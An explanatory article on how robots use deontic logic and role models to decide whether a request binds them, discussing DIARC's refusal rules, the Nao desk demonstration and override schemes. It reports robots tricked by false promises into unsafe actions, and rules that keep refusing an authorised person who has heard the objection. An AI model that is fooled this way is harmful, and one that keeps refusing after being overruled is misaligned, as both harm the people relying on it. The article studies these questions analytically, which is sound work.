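# How robots can represent teams, roles and actions to work out their obligations

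## What a robot must know to tell whether a request binds it

A robot that works among people receives many requests, and only some of them create a duty to act. How a robot can tell which ones do is a question in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work and talk together. Researchers express duties in the notation of deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. They use the theory of multi-agent organisations to describe who belongs to which team and what position each member holds. A request here is any utterance by which one party tries to get another to do something, whether an order, a question or a plea (much of the literature says "directive"). An obligation is something an agent must do or bring about under a given set of rules.

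*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) gives three short invented dialogues in which a robot says "Okay" when it should not. A stranger in the street asks the robot to follow, and it does. A care-home resident asks the robot for help in their room, and it goes, although it was supposed to stay available in the common area. A contractor asks for one more floor plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

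Each robot makes a different mistake. The robot in the street cannot represent relationships, or reasons badly about them, so it concludes that it must obey a person who has no link to it. The care-home robot does have obligations to the resident, but it misunderstands its role, the position whose duties it is filling at that hour, and this request falls outside those duties. The robot asked for a plank is right to fetch something, but it does not understand property, so it treats the request as permission to take any plank within reach.

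The stranger and the resident use almost the same words, so a robot could not tell the two cases apart just by understanding language better. It has to know who is speaking and what job it is doing at the time. The care-home verdict is the one a reader might dispute. Briggs and colleagues reach it by stipulating that the robot's place was in the common area. If the resident had fallen, most people would probably want the robot to go.

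### Five conditions for accepting a request

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, had already listed five "felicity conditions" that must hold before a robot accepts a request to act. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that an utterance such as "I name this ship" takes effect only when the right person says it in the right circumstances.

1. Knowledge: does the robot have the know-how for X?
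2. Capacity: does the robot's body allow it to carry out X at this moment, and does it ordinarily?
3. Goal priority and timing: can the robot do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does the robot's social role oblige it to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing X violate any normative principle?

Capacity and timing are easy to confuse. A robot with two working arms and a more urgent task has the capacity to do X but fails on timing. It would fail on capacity if one of the arms it needed were broken. If the robot can learn new tasks, not knowing how to do X is a poor reason to refuse until it has worked out whether it could learn X, from whom, and whether it could do so in the time the speaker expects.

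The unease about robots that refuse concerns the last two conditions. Few people object when a robot declines because it lacks the skill or strength. According to Briggs and Scheutz, most earlier systems could give only ignorance or inability as a reason for refusing, while machine ethics researchers worked separately on whether an action is permissible. No existing architecture covered all five conditions, and Briggs and Scheutz built a first attempt into DIARC, a robot control architecture.

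The wording of the fourth condition changed between the two papers. In 2015 the question was whether the robot's "social role" obliges it; in 2021 the heading was the same, but the question referred to the robot's "team role". Briggs and colleagues do not comment on the change, which may only be one of phrasing, but the two terms apply to different cases. "Team role" suits the care-home robot, which has a post and colleagues who count on it. It suits the street case less well, because the robot and the stranger share no team. It also doesn't explain why the robot must leave the neighbour's fence alone, since the neighbour belongs to nobody's team. A model based on a literal reading of "team role" would need another way to represent duties to outsiders.

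### Understanding a request and agreeing to it

A robot must understand what a speaker wants before it can apply these conditions, but understanding a request does not commit the robot to it. The psychologist Herbert Clark divided communication into four levels. The listener attends to the speaker, perceives the signal, understands its literal meaning, and recognizes what the speaker is proposing that they do, which Clark called uptake. *Uptake, Clarification and Argumentation* (Schlöder, 2014) divides this last level in two. Weak uptake means that both parties know what the speaker has proposed and what duties would follow from agreeing to it. Uptake becomes strong when they commit themselves, so that those duties hold.

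Schlöder's example is the question "Can you get the butter?" A listener who answers "Salted or unsalted?" is still working out what the words refer to. One who asks whether to bring it over knows which butter is meant, but not whether the speaker wants it or is only asking about ability. One who asks *why* has understood the request but has not agreed to it. This listener has reached weak uptake (understanding) but not strong uptake (agreement), and the five conditions apply between the two. Briggs and Scheutz give the similar example "Could you deliver the package?", which a robot may correctly interpret as a request and still have reason to turn down.

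On Schlöder's account, after weak uptake the listener owes the speaker a relevant reply, which may be a refusal or a question about the request. After strong uptake, the listener owes the action itself until the project succeeds or fails. Traum and Allen, in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, had earlier built the duty to reply into a working program, the dialogue manager of a transport-planning assistant called TRAINS. The program kept a stack of pending conversational duties for each speaker and dealt with those before it pursued its own intentions. Under its rules, the hearer of a request must accept or reject it and make the decision known.

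One sentence in the same paper makes a much stronger claim, that a command or request creates an obligation to *perform* the requested action. Only the weaker claim fits the paper's own example of a stranger who asks for the time. The two people share no plan, and the one with the watch may not care whether the stranger finds out the time, yet people typically respond. The robot in the street likewise owes the stranger an answer, which can be a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't come with you."

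### A notation for duties

Deontic logic became a full branch of symbolic logic with the work of G. H. von Wright in 1951. Its basic operator is O. If φ stands for a statement such as "the robot is in the common area", then Oφ means that φ is obligatory. Permission (P) and prohibition (F, for "forbidden") follow by definition, with ¬ for "not":

- Pφ = ¬O¬φ: φ is permitted when there is no obligation that φ be false.
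- Fφ = O¬φ: φ is forbidden when there is an obligation that φ be false.

Every φ is then obligatory, forbidden or neither, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) uses "optional" for those that are neither. These classes are mutually exclusive only if obligations never conflict, that is, if Oφ and O¬φ are never both true. That assumption is harder to maintain for robots that serve several people.

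In English, "The robot may not follow her" can mean that the robot is forbidden to follow (O¬φ) or that it is free to stay behind (¬Oφ, or equivalently P¬φ). A robot that confuses the two can mistake a favour for an offence, or the reverse.

Plain O also leaves out who has to act, so "It is obligatory that the fence stays whole" assigns the job to nobody. Logicians therefore add an operator for agency, and E(r)φ can stand for "agent r sees to it that φ". If φ is "the fence is damaged", O¬E(r)φ forbids the robot to damage the fence, which is a duty that a builder's robot has. A security robot might have the duty OE(r)¬φ, which requires it to make sure that the fence stays undamaged and, on most accounts, to stop other people from damaging it.

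Finally, the robot must know to whom it owes the duty. *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* (Markovich, 2019) builds on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's view that one party's claim always corresponds to another party's duty. A directed obligation has a bearer, a, and a counterparty, b, and is written O(a→b)φ: "a has a duty towards b that φ". Classical formal theories of rights mostly left out the counterparty. Herrestad and Krogh called this a loss of direction, since the formula then shows that someone must act but not for whom.

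In Hohfeld's example, X owns a salad and signs a contract with Y never to eat it. If X eats it anyway, X wrongs Y but not A, B or C, who have no such contract. So X is free to eat the salad as far as they are concerned, but not as far as Y is concerned. Similarly, suppose the care-home robot owes the manager a duty to stay in the common area but owes the resident no such duty. It would be free to leave as far as the resident is concerned, but it would still wrong the manager by leaving. If, when dealing with the resident, the robot checked only what it owes the resident, it would miss its duty to the manager.

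Property rights, unlike contracts, can bind the robot even though the neighbour never agreed anything with it. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) explains ownership as a series of two-party relations. A landowner has the same claim against every other person individually, that they stay off the land unless the owner consents. A formal model can write this as a conjunction with one directed duty for every other agent. On this analysis, the robot and the contractor each owe the neighbour a duty to leave the fence alone, even though the robot and the neighbour have never met.

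Briggs and colleagues discuss a variant in which the contractor asks for a plank "from the fence next door". They write that the robot could then take the request to imply consent. But the claim belongs to the neighbour, and ordinarily only the neighbour can waive it. The robot can infer consent if it may assume that the contractor has already asked the neighbour.

The logic that Markovich and colleagues use rules out contradictory duties from one agent to the same counterparty, since O(a→b)φ implies that φ is permitted as between a and b. They add no assumptions about how different duties interact, so a robot may owe the contractor one thing and the neighbour its opposite without any contradiction in the formulas.

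### Able, permitted, obliged

The Stanford Encyclopedia's opening example, a borrowed car, can show the difference between being obliged, permitted and able to do something. You are obliged to return your friend's car by noon. You are permitted to return it with a full charge, but not obliged to, because nobody can fault you for returning it with the charge it had when you took it. You are also able to keep the car until evening, but that doesn't mean you are permitted to. Likewise, a robot strong enough to pull a board off a fence can't tell from its strength whether it is permitted to do so.

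Ability limits obligation. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, discuss the principle that "ought implies can", often credited to Kant, which says that an agent can be obliged to do A only if A is possible for it. Ordinary talk tends to follow this principle. In an exchange that Schlöder and Fernández, in *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake*, take from the British National Corpus, one speaker refuses to bring some things round to a house because he can't open the door. The reply is "That's alright", and nobody asks whether he had a duty to come. A robot therefore has good reason to check its knowledge and capacity early. If it passes those checks, it still has to work out whether its role obliges it to act and whether a norm forbids the action.

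### The reasoning task

Put together, the task has two inputs. One is a set of facts: who is asking and how that person stands to the robot, what role and current duties the robot has, what action the speaker wants, which objects it would use and who owns them. The other is a set of norms, rules that make actions obligatory, permitted or forbidden for certain agents in certain conditions. Briggs and colleagues point out that norms and their relative weights vary between cultures, so a designer cannot fix this second input once for every robot. Traum and Allen give an informal test that turns the inputs into a verdict, here applied to a robot r and a requested result φ:

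- r is *obliged* if the facts and norms together entail OE(r)φ.
- r is *forbidden* to act if they entail O¬E(r)φ.
- r is *permitted but not obliged* if they entail neither.

Under a rule of standard deontic logic, the robot is forbidden to do what the resident asks. The rule is that if p guarantees q, then an obligation that p implies an obligation that q. Being in the common area guarantees not being in the resident's room, so the robot's duty to be in the common area implies a duty not to be in the room. The robot is therefore forbidden to follow the resident there, even if no norm mentions following residents.

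The same rule explains why the robot's obligation to supply a plank did not oblige it to take one from the fence. An obligation to supply a plank from the contractor's van would also oblige the robot to supply a plank, but an obligation to supply a plank does not oblige it to supply any particular one. The robot had to look for a permitted way to supply a plank, and tearing up the fence was not permitted.

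The stranger's request is permitted but not obligatory, provided that the robot is not needed elsewhere. But a robot can also reach this verdict through ignorance. Pφ means only that there is no obligation to the contrary, so a robot whose norms contain nothing about property will conclude that it may take the neighbour's fence. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses such gaps in legal systems, where no authority has yet commanded, prohibited or permitted some practice. Standard deontic logic has no fourth class for such practices. One remedy is an extra operator meaning "according to this body of rules", which distinguishes "the rules permit it" from "the rules do not cover it". A robot that can make this distinction could ask someone before touching the fence.

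A robot may correctly conclude that it is permitted but not obliged to do what someone asks, and still not know whether to do it. Suppose a stranger asks an idle robot to hold a door. Read literally, the fourth condition makes the robot refuse, because no role obliges it to help. Schlöder's conditions would have a cooperative robot help unless it has a reason not to, because only the person making the request needs a positive reason for it. Schlöder's rule seems the better default for a robot in a care home or a hospital lobby, but it makes the check for prohibitions more important, because the lack of a duty would no longer stop the robot from acting.

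## Inference rules that turn a command into a goal

Briggs and Scheutz's 2015 system puts each command through a short series of if-then rules before the robot acts on it. The system uses DIARC, a robot architecture made up of separate programs that exchange facts. Among these programs, the dialogue component handles the conversation, the belief component stores facts and derives conclusions from them, and the goal manager stores and runs scripts for actions such as walking.

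Suppose a person β tells the robot α to walk forward. The language software turns the sentence into the fact want(β, φ), where φ is the result that β wants α to bring about. This fact only records β's wish, and the inference rules determine whether the wish becomes a goal.

### From a wish to a goal

The central rule has two conditions (∧ means "and", ⇒ means "then"):

- obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

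The robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and does not have permission to leave φ undone.

The second condition is needed because Briggs and Scheutz derive obl and per from separate rules, so obl(α, φ) and per(α, ¬φ) can both hold. In effect, obl(α, φ) is a provisional duty, and per(α, ¬φ) is an excuse that cancels it. In standard deontic logic the second condition would be redundant, because permission to leave φ undone is the absence of an obligation to achieve it.

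A single role is enough to create the obligation (∨ means "or"):

- obl<sub>R1</sub>(α, β, φ) ∨ … ∨ obl<sub>Rn</sub>(α, β, φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

The left side is a list of directed obligations, each owed to β because of some role. The right side omits β, so the robot's final obligation is no longer owed to anyone specified. The rule also doesn't resolve conflicts where one role requires φ and another requires the opposite.

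Briggs and Scheutz wrote out two roles that a person can hold over the robot, supervisor and administrator:

- Supervisor: want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl<sub>R1</sub>(α, β, φ)
- Administrator: want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl<sub>R2</sub>(α, β, φ)

A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue any goal except those on a list reserved for administrators. The rule for administrators covers only the goals on that list, although Briggs and Scheutz describe them as an addition to what a supervisor may ask. An administrator who wanted the robot to do something else, such as sit down, would also have to count as its supervisor.

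The excuse comes from two rules about safety (∃ means "there is some", ∀ means "for every"):

- ∃α: hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)
- unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α: per(α, ¬φ)

A goal is unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot, and every agent has permission not to pursue an unsafe goal. This permission is weaker than a prohibition, but it has the same effect on commands, because a commanded result becomes a goal only through the central rule, and the permission blocks that rule. If the robot also had goals of its own, the permission wouldn't stop it from pursuing unsafe ones.

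Almost any action could harm someone, so these rules need others that specify when harm is a real prospect. Under the edge rule that Briggs and Scheutz wrote for the demonstration, moving one metre forward may harm the robot if there is no support ahead and the robot knows of no exception. Where no such rule applies, the robot treats the action as safe. Ackerman's summary in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* is that a thing is okay to do if the robot doesn't know that it's dangerous.

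### The order of the checks

The dialogue component runs four checks in a fixed order.

1. Is the utterance a request for the robot to do something? If not, the remaining checks do not apply.
2. Does the goal manager have a way to achieve φ? If not, the robot says, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that."
3. Can the belief component derive the goal from the rules above? If not, a function looks up which facts blocked it and builds an explanation from them. Briggs and Scheutz wrote this function by hand and wanted a more general one.
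4. Did the goal fail once the goal manager had it? If so, the robot gives the recorded reason, or "Sorry, I cannot do that" if there is none. Otherwise it says "Okay."

These checks follow a different order from the five acceptance conditions. Know-how still comes first, but social role and permissibility come next, together, in the third check. No rule tests physical capacity in advance, so the robot discovers that it can't do something only when the attempt fails.

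A later version of DIARC can check whether it is able to perform an action before starting it. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes a robot that a person teaches to squat by raising its arms, crouching down, standing up and lowering its arms. When the person then asks for a squat, the robot checks each step before moving, finds no way to crouch, and refuses for that reason.

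### At the edge of the table

The best-known demonstration of the 2015 system uses a Nao, a humanoid robot about 23 inches tall, standing on an office desk. The speaker, called CommX in the transcript, has the authority to command the robot. CommX tells it to sit down and then to stand up, and it does both.

CommX then says "Walk forward", which becomes want(commX, movedOneMeter(self)). The supervisor rule yields an obligation. The belief component holds no facts about an edge, so the robot has no excuse and adopts the goal. The walking script turns on the sonar sensors, which find no support in front of the robot. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and stores ahead(noSupport) as a new fact and as the reason for the failure. The fourth check finds that reason, and the robot replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

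So the first refusal came from a sensor test inside the walking script, not from the permissibility rules. The robot had already accepted the goal, and without that test the script would have walked it off the edge of the desk.

CommX repeats the command. The obligation is the same as before, but ahead(noSupport) is now among the robot's beliefs, and the safety rules have something to work on:

1. There is no support ahead, and the robot knows of no exception.
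2. So moving one metre may harm the robot.
3. So moving one metre is unsafe.
4. So the robot has permission not to move: per(self, ¬movedOneMeter(self)).
5. So the central rule does not yield the goal.

This time the command fails at the third check and never reaches the goal manager. The robot answers, "But, it is unsafe."

CommX now says, "I will catch you", and the robot replies "Okay." Briggs and Scheutz do not write out the fact this promise adds, but it must serve as the exception in the edge rule. There is still no support ahead, and the robot's obligation to CommX hasn't changed, but the robot can no longer derive that walking forward may harm it. It therefore has no excuse to refuse, so when CommX says "Walk forward" a third time, the robot adopts the goal and walks.

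The sonar test stopped the first attempt, and the edge of the desk was still in the same place, so the test should have stopped the third attempt too. Briggs and colleagues, who retell the exchange, explain why the third attempt passes the third check, but not why the sonar test didn't stop it. Presumably the walking script also takes the exception into account.

No rule tests whether the promise is true. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, Briggs and Scheutz call the robot "credulous" and admit that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. Briggs had already argued in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) that people can deceive a morally sensitive robot even in very simple tasks, so good rules for well-formed problems are not enough.

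The 2022 version of DIARC adds a rule that the robot may accept a fact it cannot check only from someone it trusts. In one example, a person tells a robot to walk backward, and it refuses because it has no rear sensors. The person assures it that the area behind it is safe, but this person is not on its list of trusted people. The robot replies that it cannot know the area is safe "because I do not trust you". Scheutz and colleagues note that this may offend people, and suggest that the robot could explain that it accepts such facts only from a specific set of individuals. A robot with this rule would have stayed on the desk unless it had a reason to trust CommX.

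### A refusal based on who is asking

Briggs and Scheutz also demonstrated a refusal that depended on the speaker's role. They report it in one sentence, without tracing the robot's inferences, but news coverage of their videos gives the details. Gephardt Daily's *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’* describes a video in which a robot named Shafer declines to walk into a wall of stacked objects. The person says that the wall is not solid, and Shafer walks through it. In the next video, another robot, Dempster, faces the same situation, but the person tells it to turn off its obstacle detection. In *What if robots learn to say no?*, Armbrecht (2015) reports that Dempster answers, "You are not authorized to do that."

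The supervisor and administrator rules would produce this answer if turning off obstacle detection is an administrator goal and the speaker is only a supervisor. The supervisor rule then fails because the goal is on the reserved list, and the administrator rule fails because the speaker is not an administrator. Neither role creates an obligation, so the central rule has none to apply to.

Reserving this goal makes sense because the safety rules depend on facts from the sensors, and whoever can turn off the sensors can keep those rules from applying. But a supervisor could get the same result with a false statement. Dempster's rules stop an unauthorised person from turning off its obstacle detection, while Shafer discounts what the same kind of detection has found because someone says the wall isn't solid. Gephardt Daily attributes Dempster's refusal to a lack of trust in the person, but the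 published rules refer to rank and not to trust.

### Would the robot follow the care-home resident?

The rules are short enough to apply by hand to the three invented dialogues from 2021. They correctly imply that the robot has no obligation to obey the stranger in the street, because the stranger is neither its supervisor nor its administrator.

The 2015 rules give the wrong result for the care-home resident. They can express the robot's general obligations to the resident only by listing the resident as its superior. Going to someone's room is not an administrator goal, so the supervisor rule yields an obligation. As far as the robot knows, nobody would be harmed, so it has no excuse. The robot says "Okay" and leaves the common area, as it does in the dialogue.

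Only the reserved list limits what a supervisor may ask. A designer could put "leave the common area" on that list, but isAdminGoal(φ) has no parameter for time or shift, so the robot would refuse to leave for any resident or nurse, even during hours when its job was to visit rooms. Removing the residents from the list of superiors would be worse, because the robot would then have no obligation to do anything they asked.

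A better repair would be a new rule that excuses the robot from any request that conflicts with its current post. Briggs and Scheutz allow for this when they say social roles could in theory affect permissibility as well as obligation. But the robot would need a record of its post. In the published rules, both kinds of obligation start from want(β, φ), so the robot's only duties come from somebody's wishes. It has no way to represent "stay in the common area until six" as part of a job.

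The result for the contractor's request is also wrong, but for a different reason. The safety rules cover only harm to *agents*, and a fence is not an agent, so they don't stop the robot from tearing a board off it.

### What the demonstrations establish

Briggs and Scheutz call their videos "proof-of-concept interactions" and leave systematic evaluation to future work. They planned to generate many requests and situations, such as a busy robot or one with broken arms, run them through the system with simulated speech, and ask people online whether the replies were appropriate. They also planned a study in which people would instruct a Nao in person to knock down towers of soda cans. The videos show that the rules can run on a real robot and produce sensible replies in a few situations that Briggs and Scheutz chose, but not how often the robot would wrongly accept or refuse requests in a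 real workplace.

Briggs and Scheutz had already used the tower task to study how people react to a refusal. As a participant came in, the robot finished building a red tower and said it was proud of it. For one group, the robot knocked the tower down when told to. For the other, it protested, more emotionally each time, and complied only at the fourth command. Everyone in the first group had the red tower knocked down, but 12 of the 23 people who saw the protests left it standing. The experiment didn't test the inference rules, because a human operator controlled the robot. It also isn't clear that the participants found the protests convincing, since Briggs says in Steve Mirsky's interview *Getting Robots to Say No* (2016) that some of them may have concluded that the robot would never knock the tower down.

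The four 2022 demonstrations used autonomous robots, but each isolated a single reason for refusing. Scheutz and colleagues describe their methods as "very limited".

### Which refusals a person can override

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) makes overrides central, which the 2015 rules lack. It is a position paper that sketches a design and leaves building it to later work. It starts from ten examples of justified refusal. In one, a robot guide dog won't step into the road because a driver is running a red light. In another, a nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. In others, a taxi refuses an illegal U-turn, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails, and a cleaning robot leaves a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor.

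Slavkovik and colleagues sort the grounds for these refusals into three kinds. The grounds are objective if evidence shows that refusing is necessary, as with the guide dog. They are normative if a law or an ethical norm conflicts with the command, as with the phishing emails. The cleaning robot's grounds are practical, since complying would disrupt an efficient division of work.

The life cycle that they propose for a command begins with whether the task is feasible. The machine then considers safety, norms and efficiency, and either accepts or refuses with reasons. A refusal need not end the matter. The user can try to override it, which sends the machine back to deliberate again. To do so, the user has to show that they have the authority and agree to take on liability for the result. Not every refusal is open to this:

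| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

Some of these verdicts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Slavkovik and colleagues write that a guide dog's owner should not be able to force it into the road, because the harm would be direct and serious. Yet the table lets users override refusals made for their own safety. The paper also rules out overrides that endanger nearby workers, because those workers cannot consent to the risk. The people who would receive the phishing emails can't consent either, but that refusal counts as "unethical", so the user can override it.

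The scheme handles the case of the care-home resident better than the 2015 rules do. Slavkovik and colleagues want the machine to rank its responsibilities and to refuse a request that matters less than something else it has to do. A robot could then stay in the common area for efficiency. If the resident had fallen, the emergency override would let them call the robot to their room. Both results seem right, but they depend on the ranking, and the paper doesn't explain how to construct one.

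Slavkovik and colleagues read the five conditions of the 2015 scheme, in order, as a "hierarchical chain of tests for adopting a goal". They class knowledge and capacity as objective or safety requirements, timing as practical, and social role and permissibility as normative. This describes the list fairly, but the program considers role and permissibility before it determines capacity. They also object that the scheme ignores the robot's own schedule and plans. This is true of the published rules, none of which sets a goal's priority or compares one task with another, although the list includes "goal priority and timing" and the derived goal has a slot for a priority.

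The 2026 life cycle also has a gap. It starts with a command from a "user" but has no separate step for checking the speaker's authority until the user asks for an override. A command from the stranger in the street might get quite far through the cycle before the robot found a reason to refuse it. With the supervisor and administrator rules, the robot can settle that case at once.

### Should a robot refuse authorised people at all?

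People disagree about whether a robot may refuse someone who has authority over it, though it is easy to accept that it may refuse a stranger. Slavkovik and colleagues state the objection in their introduction that machines, unlike people, exist to do our bidding and so should carry out our will. Mirsky (2025), in *Bad AI, Good AI*, calls it a prevalent assumption that artificial teammates should be compliant and obedient. There is also a safety argument for obedience. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, notes that highly capable systems that don't obey people carry substantially higher risks, from property damage to loss of life.

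The main reply is that people with authority make mistakes. In the Scientific American essay, a distracted owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, thinking it has reached the dining table. The robot is still in the kitchen, so it pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. The owner had the authority to give the command, but meant the oil for the salad. Briggs adds in the 2016 interview that the person in charge may not know about a hazard, or may accept more risk than the system's designers would. Other people may also have a stake in the outcome. If someone maliciously orders a robot off a cliff, a refusal protects the robot's owner and the rest of the team.

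A refusal can also help the person get what they want. Briggs and colleagues rewrite Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot sent to fetch selenium circles the deposit, unable to both obey its order and protect itself. In their version, the robot reports that caustic vapours might damage it, the engineer explains that the crew may die without the selenium, and the robot goes ahead. Ackerman likewise says of the 2015 demonstrations that an explained refusal lets the person supply whatever was missing.

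Researchers disagree about whether such refusals count as disobedience. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing true disobedience with behaviour that merely fails to conform. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that a refusal is genuine disobedience from the user's point of view, however the developers implemented it. Both descriptions fit the robot on the desk, which disobeyed CommX by following a rule that Briggs and Scheutz had written. The practical question is therefore whether the judgement of the designers, who wrote the rules in advance, should prevail over that of the person who can see the situation.

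The answer depends partly on how much the robot understands. Milli and colleagues model a robot that estimates what its owner wants and may disobey orders based on that estimate. They find that errors in the robot's model of its owner can easily affect both how obedient it is and how much it helps the owner. The robot on the desk had a rule about edges but no model of CommX.

These replies make a good case that a robot should be able to *object* to an authorised person, but a weaker one that it should keep refusing once that person has heard the objection and still wants to go ahead. The 2015 rules handle this badly. If an administrator said, "I know you may fall, walk anyway", the robot would still refuse, because its excuse does not depend on who is asking. Yet it would walk for a supervisor who falsely promised to catch it. Slavkovik and colleagues would let someone with the right authority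 knowingly risk the robot, but not the people around it, in an emergency. That seems a better rule, provided the robot can tell who has that authority.

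## Representing relationships and the power to make requests that bind

Authority holds between particular parties. A ward manager may direct a hospital's delivery robot but not the surgical robot next door. The 2015 rules recorded this relationship as isSuperiorOf(β, α), meaning that β is α's superior. They took such facts as given, and no published rule derived β's position from other facts or ended it.

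### From labels to pairs

Many models of roles start with a label that names only one party. Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, first write an agent in a role as Role(agent), so Student(Jake) means that Jake is a student. Their norms have the form R ∧ C ⇒ A: if the actors have the roles in R and the conditions in C hold, then action A suits those roles. For example, an on-duty police officer can ticket a speeding driver:

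- {Police(X), Driver(Y)} ∧ {on_duty(X) ∧ speeding(Y)} ⇒ issue_tickets(X, Y)

Labels are enough for speeding tickets, because any officer on duty may ticket any speeding driver. They are not enough for a duty such as marking homework, which a teacher owes only to their own students. Suppose a robot called Nao teaches Jake, and a human teacher, Maria, teaches Jesse. The norm "teachers mark students' homework", written with the labels Teacher(X) and Student(Y), would give Nao and Maria each a duty to both students, creating four duties instead of two. Student(Jake) does not include Jake's teacher, so the robot cannot tell from it who must mark Jake's homework.

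Williams and colleagues acknowledge that roles written this way are "not inherently relational". They propose replacing each label with a pair, {role_of(A, B), inverse_role_of(B, A)}, which records the relationship from both sides. For teaching, the pair is {teacher_of(X, Y), student_of(Y, X)}.

When two relations are inverses, such as "before" and "after", a program needs to store only one of them. *Specifying and Monitoring Obligations in Open Multiagent Systems using Semantic Web Technology* (Fornara, 2011) expresses obligations in OWL, a standard language for describing things and their relations on the web. A designer can declare in OWL that two relations are inverses, and standard software then infers the one that wasn't stored.

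The robot can also work out the pair from other facts. Williams and colleagues give this rule:

- {teach_course(X, Z) ∧ enroll_in_course(Y, Z)} ⇒ {teacher_of(X, Y), student_of(Y, X)}

Suppose the robot knows teach_course(Nao, algebra) and enroll_in_course(Jake, algebra). Z must be the same course in both conditions, and here it is algebra. With Nao as X and Jake as Y, the robot concludes teacher_of(Nao, Jake) and student_of(Jake, Nao). Jesse is enrolled only in Maria's history course, so the rule does not link Jesse to Nao, and Nao has no duty to mark Jesse's homework. The robot can work out these relationships from a timetable and a class list, without anyone entering the pairs by hand. Williams and colleagues offered the rule as a preliminary sketch and did not implement it.

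### Five relationships for robots

Williams and colleagues draw on Confucian ethics, which has five central relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. They thought only friendship clearly applied to robots, so they proposed a different five.

| Relationship | Symmetrical? | Based on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and ownee | No | Ownership | An elderly person and their service robot |
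| Supervisor and subordinate | No | Position in an organisation | An employee who gives a robot a cleaning job |
| Adept and novice | No | Expertise | A robot tutor and a child |
| Teammates | Yes | Position in an organisation | A robot that does maintenance beside an astronaut |
| Friends | Yes | Social ties | A companion robot and a child in hospital |

In a symmetrical relationship both parties have the same role, so teammate_of(A, B) implies teammate_of(B, A). In the other three, swapping the names changes who is in charge or who knows more. The robot can be the senior party, as when a robot tutor is the adept and a child is the novice.

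Designers may extend this "relational core", and would have to for a care home. A resident does not own the robot, supervise it or learn from it, and "friend" would be a strange basis for a duty to bring medicine. The 2015 rules required residents to be listed as the robot's superiors before it could have duties to them. Adding a relationship such as carer and client would remove that requirement.

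A designer must also decide whether a relationship applies to named people or to a class of people. An owner is usually a specific person or group, but a service robot in a public place may have to treat anyone it can identify as a customer as its supervisor, according to Williams and colleagues. Using a class lets the robot serve people it has never met, but "supervisor" implies too much authority, since a café customer can order a coffee but can't tell the robot to close for the day.

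### Why a relationship is not enough

In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams built a working program around relationships, which it stores as a network. Each agent is a point and each relationship is a labelled line, such as Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student). One line can carry several pairs of roles, so the same person can be both a robot's friend and its supervisor.

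A norm in this program combines a context, a relationship, an action and one of the operators O, P and F. One such norm forbids a teacher to give a student answers during an exam:

- taking_exam(a<sub>j</sub>) ∧ Rel(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F Act(a<sub>i</sub>, give_answer(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>))

When someone asks the robot for an answer, the program looks for norms that forbid the action and whose conditions are true. If it finds any, the robot can refuse and cite them to explain why. The notation has an operator for obligatory actions, but the published algorithm checks only for forbidden ones. An empty search therefore shows that no norm forbids the action, but not whether the robot has a duty to do it.

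The algorithm's verdict also doesn't depend on who is asking. The relationship in a norm is between the robot and the person the action affects, who may not be the speaker. In one scene that Wen and colleagues filmed, a person in an office asks the robot to tell Riley to take out the trash. In one version of its refusal, the robot explains that Riley is its supervisor. The verdict would be the same whether the speaker was a stranger or the head of the company.

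The robot can tell those two speakers apart only if it represents normative power, the capacity to create, change or cancel someone's obligations by an act such as a request. A supervisor's "Please follow me" gives the robot a duty to follow, but the same words from the stranger in Briggs and colleagues' dialogue do not.

### How words create a duty

*Formal Specification of Artificial Institutions Using the Event Calculus* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) shows how software can represent this difference. An artificial institution is a digital counterpart of a human one, such as property or an auction. The Event Calculus is a logic for tracking which facts hold when, and which events start or end them.

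In their model, an ordinary request creates only a "precommitment". The receiver can turn it into a commitment by agreeing or cancel it by refusing. If the receiver does neither before a deadline, it lapses. The stranger's request therefore leaves the robot free to decline or even to say nothing, whereas Traum and Allen's dialogue program had a duty to reply.

Someone with the right power can skip the receiver's agreement. In Fornara and Colombetti's example, Bob, who may be Mark's boss, has the power to commit Mark to making some photocopies between times 2 and 5. It works as follows:

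1. Bob sends Mark a message declaring that Mark is committed to making the copies.
2. The system checks that Bob has the power to create this commitment.
3. It checks any other conditions, just as an auction may open only after a set time.
4. If both checks succeed, the declaration *counts as* creating the commitment, and Mark owes Bob the copies.

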